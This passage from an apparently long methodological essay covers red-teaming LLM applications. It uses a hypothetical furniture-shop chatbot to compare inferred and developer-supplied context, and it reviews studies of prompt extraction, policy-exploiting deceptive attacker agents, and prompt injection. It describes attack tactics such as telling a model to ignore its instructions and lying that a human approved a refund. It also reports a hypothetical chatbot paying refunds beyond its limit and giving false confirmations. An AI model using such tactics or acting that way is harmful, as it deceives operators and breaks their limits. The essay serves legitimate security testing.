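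Claim 8 is true, and the earlier paired probes made it likely, but it stays under testimony because the tests confirm the behaviour without showing which component causes it. The client could settle claims 8 to 10 in a few minutes by showing the tester the prompt, providing a staff account and describing what happens to a referral. If the client wants a strictly black-box test, all three remain open.

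### Passing the results on

The attack generator and the grader should receive the verdict with each claim, because the generator can reasonably act on a doubtful claim, but a grader that relies on one may produce false results for the rest of the test.

| Verdict | What the attack generator receives | What the grader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by effect | The claim as a fact, with the success rate, account type and date | The same, plus the client's answer on whether the behaviour is intended |
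| Resting on testimony | A lead to try cheaply, labelled as the target's own statement | A note to send any verdict that depends on it to a person |
| Contradicted | The corrected claim | The corrected claim, with the evidence |

The grader needs the client's answer because a test can show what Oakline does but not what the shop wants. Nine referrals and one payment at $55 fit either a $50 rule that the model sometimes breaks or a rule that lets it make an exception for some customers. If the client won't say which rule applies, the grader should report such payments as probable breaches.

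Both contradicted claims also belong in the test report. The generator shouldn't attack a delivery tool that doesn't exist, but if a real customer believed Oakline, they would wait at home on the wrong day. Claim 12 becomes "paid one of ten requests for $55", so refunds between $50 and $100 are worth attacking. The shop should hear about that payment at once, since the tester got it just by asking.

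## Inferred context compared with context from the developer

Oakline's client could settle three of the tester's open claims in a few minutes, but inference is still useful because inferred and supplied context tend to contain different errors. Inference misses whatever the probes never triggered. Developers describe what they meant to build, which may differ from the application that customers use.

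### The four parts of the profile

| Part | Inferred context | Supplied context |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Usually right after a few ordinary questions, but the tester may mistake something the application merely tolerates, such as decorating advice, for part of its job | Right about the intended job, but rarely mentions what else the application will do |
| Limits | Good for limits that a probe ran into, blank for the others | A full list of the intended rules, with no sign of how often the model breaks them |
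| Tools | Most of the tools it names are real, but it can miss half of them or more | Exact names and arguments, but the permissions may be the ones the developer assumes |
| Users | Reliable only for the types of account the tester has | Names each intended kind of user, but not people who reach the application some other way |

Supplied context takes the tester much less time to obtain. Oakline's tester sent at least 145 messages to learn the application's purpose, locate two refusals and find the refund limits. Reading the system prompt and three tool definitions would take about ten minutes, though someone at the client must first collect the material, remove any passwords and approve its release.

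It is harder to say which source is more accurate. Researchers such as Wang and colleagues have measured what inference misses, but nobody seems to have measured how often developers misdescribe their own products. A copy of the system prompt from the live server should be exact on the day it is copied, but a written description depends on the writer's memory. Oakline's developer, for example, would confidently write that the refund service stops at $50.

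Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send queries. They use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to material such as documentation, source code, deployment details and internal test results. They say this material helps auditors design tests, notice likely problems and trace a failure to its cause. A tester could hardly infer the test results from outside. If Oakline's developer has already tried 500 messages about competitors, the tester can use the budget for messages about refunds instead.

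Casper and colleagues also say that black-box auditors can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system, which is a little too strong for simple filters. Oakline's tester did distinguish the card filter from the model, but needed dozens of messages to learn what the developer could have explained in a sentence.

The paper mostly reviews other research, much of it on the internals and training data of large models. It doesn't measure how much a system prompt or tool list helps someone attack an application.

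### ExtraHerO's attack test

Li and colleagues tried to measure this for recovered prompts. They took the 150 chatbot prompts from their main experiment and attacked each chatbot with a prompt injection designed to make it print a fixed phrase. They ran the attack without any recovered prompt, then with prompts recovered by six extraction methods.

| Source of the recovered prompt | Key terms recovered | Attack success rate |
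|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% |
| Output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% |
| Plain request | 16.53% | 54.00% |
| Continuing a typical opening | 19.96% | 66.67% |
| T-GPS, which repeatedly refines a draft | 10.38% | 70.67% |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% |

The success rate was at least three times as high with any recovered prompt as without one, but the researchers also changed the attack's wording. Without a recovered prompt, the message told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and print the phrase. With one, the message instead asked the chatbot to say the phrase to acknowledge that it had received some text, and the recovered prompt followed. A request for an acknowledgement looks much less like an attack, so the new wording might have raised the success rate with any text attached.

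The output2prompt result makes this explanation more plausible, because its prompts contained almost none of the real key terms. They did convey the general subject of each application, which may have helped, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the new wording. A run with the new wording and a prompt from an unrelated application would have separated the two.

Comparing the six methods with each other is fairer, because they all used the new wording. Success ranged from 40.67% to 76.67% and, except for T-GPS, roughly rose with the share of key terms recovered. So better prompts probably did help. But with only six methods, this pattern could have other causes, such as the length of the recovered texts.

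The table also has no row for the true prompt. Li and colleagues had all 150 true prompts, so one more run would have provided it. Without that run, the experiment can't show whether the 76.67% ExtraHerO reached with inferred context is close to what an attacker could achieve with the true prompt or far below it.

The paper's text and table also differ on the improvement from the worst method. The text gives it as 6.67%, but the table shows a rise from 13.33% to 40.67%, which is 27.34 percentage points. The table is probably right, because ExtraHerO's lead over T-GPS in it matches the 6.0% improvement over earlier methods that the abstract reports for this test.

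The researchers ran a similar test on the six agents that operate phones, websites and computers, but the two versions of the attack were more alike this time. Both told the agent to ignore its instructions. One then told it to finish the task, while the other named a specific action for ending the task, which an LLM had picked out of the recovered prompt. Li and colleagues report that ExtraHerO's prompts made the attack much more successful overall. The attack did less well on the web agent BrowserUse, but they found they could send that agent to a trap page by using a recovered tool for opening browser tabs. An attacker who didn't know about that tool could not have named it, so this is better evidence for the value of context than a chatbot printing a phrase.

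### Giving the attacker the developer's policy

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing supplied context. Its system, CRAFT, plays a dishonest customer talking to an airline's support agent and has the airline's full policy on matters such as cancellations.

CRAFT has four components. One picks out the policy passages relevant to the attacker's request, and another plans a false story. A third lists true facts to withhold because they would lead to a refusal, and the last holds the conversation. For instance, to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel, CRAFT might claim to have insurance and avoid mentioning that the ticket is basic economy.

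The policy helps because it shows which lie would matter, and Oakline's system prompt would do the same. The prompt lets the model refund up to $50 without asking a human, so an obvious lie is that a human has already approved the $80 refund.

The researchers removed components to see what each one contributed. With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the success rates were:

| | Without planning | With planning |
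|---|---|---|
| Without policy analysis | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| With policy analysis | 50.0% | 70.0% |

Policy analysis raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for an attacker that didn't plan and by 15 for one that did. Knowing the rules seems to help an attacker more when it works out how to exploit them. Generic attacks did worse than the full system. Emotional manipulation succeeded 50.0% of the time, and a well-known jailbreak prompt succeeded 35.0% of the time.

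These figures come from 20 airline tasks, each tried four times. The 15-point gap represents 12 extra successes in 80 attempts, so chance could account for a good part of it. Over four tries, the gap narrowed to 10 points, as CRAFT succeeded at least once on 85% of the tasks with policy analysis and 75% without it. A tester without access to the policy might therefore make up some of the difference with extra attempts.

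CRAFT gained less in a second set of 30 tasks about a retailer. Against GPT-4o, its success rate was 2.5%, compared with zero for a simulated customer who didn't plan or know the policy. Against four other models, it gained between 9 and 17 points. Each task tested a single added rule, that the agent must verify the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive. Such a simple rule has few exceptions to lie about, which may be why knowing the policy helped less.

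Nakash and colleagues judged success by the agent's actions, not its text. For the airline, they ran the tasks on an agent without a policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and checked by hand which differences broke the rules. They therefore used the rules to grade every attacker in the experiment, including those without the policy. A blind tester of a real product wouldn't have those rules to grade against. The researchers leave attacks based on partial or inferred knowledge of the policy to future work, and a comparison of inferred with supplied context would need such attacks.

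### Right guesses, wrong guesses and brute force

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) measures how an indirect prompt injection's success rate changes when the attacker knows the user's name and the name of the model. When the hidden message referred to "the user" and "the model", 12.69% of attacks succeeded. Using both correct names raised the rate by 4.1 percentage points, while getting either name wrong lowered it by 1.59 points, to 11.1%.

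On these figures, guessing is worthwhile even for an attacker who will probably be wrong. If a guess is right with probability *p*, it pays off on average when:

4.1 × *p* > 1.59 × (1 − *p*)

*p* > 1.59 ÷ 5.69 = 28%

This is rough, because the gain is for two correct names and the loss is for one wrong name. Still, it suggests that an attack generator can tolerate quite a few mistakes in a profile.

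Attackers can also make up for some missing knowledge by making many attempts. *AgentVigil* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly changes its injected text, building on the versions that worked best. With only black-box access, it reached 71% success on one set of agent tests and 70% on another, nearly double the rate of the attacks that came with those tests. Its attacks also succeeded 65% and 59% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen. Oakline's tester could hardly do the same on a live product with a limited number of queries.

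*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that attackers can carry out prompt injection and tool abuse with black-box access, while attacks such as persistent backdoors often require more access. Persuading Oakline to issue an $80 refund clearly belongs to the first group.

### Claims without a comparison

Promptfoo's *Getting started* guide says that supplying context in the "purpose" field "will significantly improve" both the test cases and the grading, but it gives no data. CRAFT's results make the claim about test cases plausible, although they come from a different system that used a detailed policy rather than a short description.

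A grader that doesn't have the $50 rule can't apply it, so the claim about grading hardly needs an experiment if the description is correct. If the description is wrong, the grading may get worse. A client who wants to measure the effect could generate two sets of tests, one with the purpose and one without, and have a person judge a sample of results without knowing which set each came from. Promptfoo generates only five tests per category by default, so the client would have to raise that number to learn much.

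The test of Palo Alto Networks' finance assistant, whose risk score rose from 11 to 71, doesn't show whether inferred context matches the developer's either. The company compared an inferred profile with no profile and didn't test one supplied by the developer. It also reports that its stock attacks got the assistant to leak its system prompt every time, so the developer's copy of the prompt might have added little in that case.

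Government testers have had much deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the American and British AI testing bodies access to its systems at various stages of development. Britain's AI Security Institute says its work benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the news site CyberScoop, the testers found several prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's systems and a jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards. Anthropic concluded that deeper access could lead to more sophisticated discoveries. This is plausible, but the companies and testing bodies all took part in the arrangement, and none of them reports what a blind team would have found in the same time.

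### How a wrong profile corrupts the grading

A mistake that lowers the attack generator's score by a point or two can completely change a grader's results. Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts on Oakline. In 10 of them, Oakline pays a refund between $50 and $100 without approval, which is a real violation. In 30 others, it correctly pays a refund of $50 or less. In the remaining 160, it pays nothing.

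Suppose a discovery agent asks Oakline about refunds, Oakline wrongly replies that only staff can issue them, and the agent writes "refunds are impossible" in the profile. The grader then treats every refund as a breach.

| Profile entry | Real violations flagged | Legitimate refunds flagged | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 without approval (correct) | 10 | 0 | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% |
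| Refunds are impossible | 10 | 30 | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
| Refunds up to $100 are allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 200 = 0% |

With "refunds are impossible" as the context, the reported rate is four times the true one, and three out of four reported breaches are ordinary refunds. If the shop fixed the real weakness completely and the tester repeated the test, the grader would still flag those 30 refunds. The rate would fall only from 20% to 15%, and the shop might conclude that its repair had barely worked.

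The mistake also affects the attacks, because the generator adapts to the grader's verdicts. If a polite request for $38 counts as a success, the generator will write more polite requests for $38 and fewer attempts to get $80. A tester can correct the score by regrading the saved conversations, but the generator will already have used some of its attempts on harmless requests.

Context from the developer can cause the same error as inferred context. A description written before the developer connected the refund tool might also say that only staff can issue refunds. The tester should therefore check a few flagged conversations by hand before trusting any total, whether the profile was inferred or supplied.

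Promptfoo lets testers give the grader more exact instructions, including examples of replies that should pass or fail. For Oakline, a $38 refund for a broken lamp should pass, and an $80 refund without approval should fail. Promptfoo also recommends limiting each custom rule to one boundary and naming any exceptions. Its sample rule bans refunds outside the return period unless the customer has a manager-approved exception code. A blind tester could easily discover the return period without learning about the code, and would then report every approved exception as a breach.

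### Choosing where to start

One reason to start with the developer's material is to save time. Another is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) applies this principle by assuming that the attacker knows the agent's prompt templates and tool definitions. This assumption is reasonable for Oakline because so many applications leak their system prompts. An attack that works only because the attacker has read the prompt still reveals a weakness.

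*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* separates knowledge of the particular situation from knowledge of the agent's design. An attacker may know the whole design without knowing which task a user has given the agent or what files it can see. The developer's material wouldn't usually include these details. A customer exploiting their own order on Oakline already knows the order number and the price, while someone attacking another customer's account has to discover them.

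The argument for starting blind is that customers use the live application. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence of how the specific system behaves in practice. Documents can't provide that evidence. Starting blind also helps in practice because a tester who has read about the $50 limit can't forget it and might not look for another one.

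### Testing blind, then opening the developer's material

A client who is willing to share can have most of the benefits of both:

1. Before the test begins, the developer collects the system prompt, tool definitions, permission settings and internal test results. Someone who isn't involved in the test keeps a dated copy, so that nobody can revise the material after seeing what the tester found.
2. The tester works blind within an agreed budget. At the end, the tester saves a final copy of the profile and of every attack conversation.
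3. The tester opens the developer's material and compares it with the profile line by line.
4. The tester treats each mismatch as a possible finding and checks it on the live application.
5. The tester writes new attacks based on the material and counts their results separately from the blind ones.
6. The tester corrects the profile and grades all the earlier conversations again.

On Oakline, the comparison might produce these mismatches:

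| Tester's profile | Developer's material | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Paid one refund of $90 | The refund service rejects anything above $50 | A finding. The model broke its rule, and the service has a higher limit than the developer thinks |
| Reports changing delivery dates, but no date changes | No tool for deliveries | A finding. Customers receive false confirmations |
| Staff accounts have the same tools, according to Oakline | No record of what the staff portal offers | Still open. The tester needs a staff account |

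Some mismatches have mundane explanations, such as an outdated prompt or a hallucinated answer, so the check on the live application comes before the report.

The Oakline prompt is short, and the tester had found both of its rules. A longer prompt would probably contain rules that the blind test missed. Each missed rule needs its own probe, because the earlier messages may not have triggered it or the model may not be following it.

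Regrading the old conversations requires no new messages to the target. In the example with 200 attempts, it would remove the 30 false breaches and lower the rate to 5%. The report should give this rate separately from the rate for the later, informed attacks, and state what the tester knew at each stage. Casper and colleagues similarly say that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

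Confidentiality needn't prevent any of this. Casper and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and interfaces that let auditors run analyses without copying the model. They had the secrets of large AI developers in mind, but for a furniture shop, a signed agreement and an hour in front of the developer's screen would probably be enough.

The combined procedure takes longer than either method alone. If the client has money for only two days of testing and just wants to fix as many problems as possible, the tester should open the material on the first morning and spend the time saved on attacks.

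### When to test blind and stop there

Blind testing is enough when the client wants to know what an outsider could do, such as how much a dishonest customer could get out of Oakline in an afternoon, or whether the shop's monitoring would notice. An attack informed by the developer would not show this, because it would use context that an outsider lacks.

Inferred context also suits comparisons of products from several vendors. If a hospital is choosing between three assistants and only one vendor shares its system prompt, that assistant may look worst because the tester knew where to attack it. Testing all three without information from the vendors, and with the same number of messages, is fairer. Sometimes inferred context is the only option because the developer won't share anything.

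The grader still needs rules to judge against. The tester can take them from what the company publishes, such as a returns policy, and concentrate on harms that don't depend on hidden instructions. A blind tester can't be sure that a $55 refund breaks Oakline's rules, but can tell without the system prompt that Oakline shouldn't read one customer's address to another.
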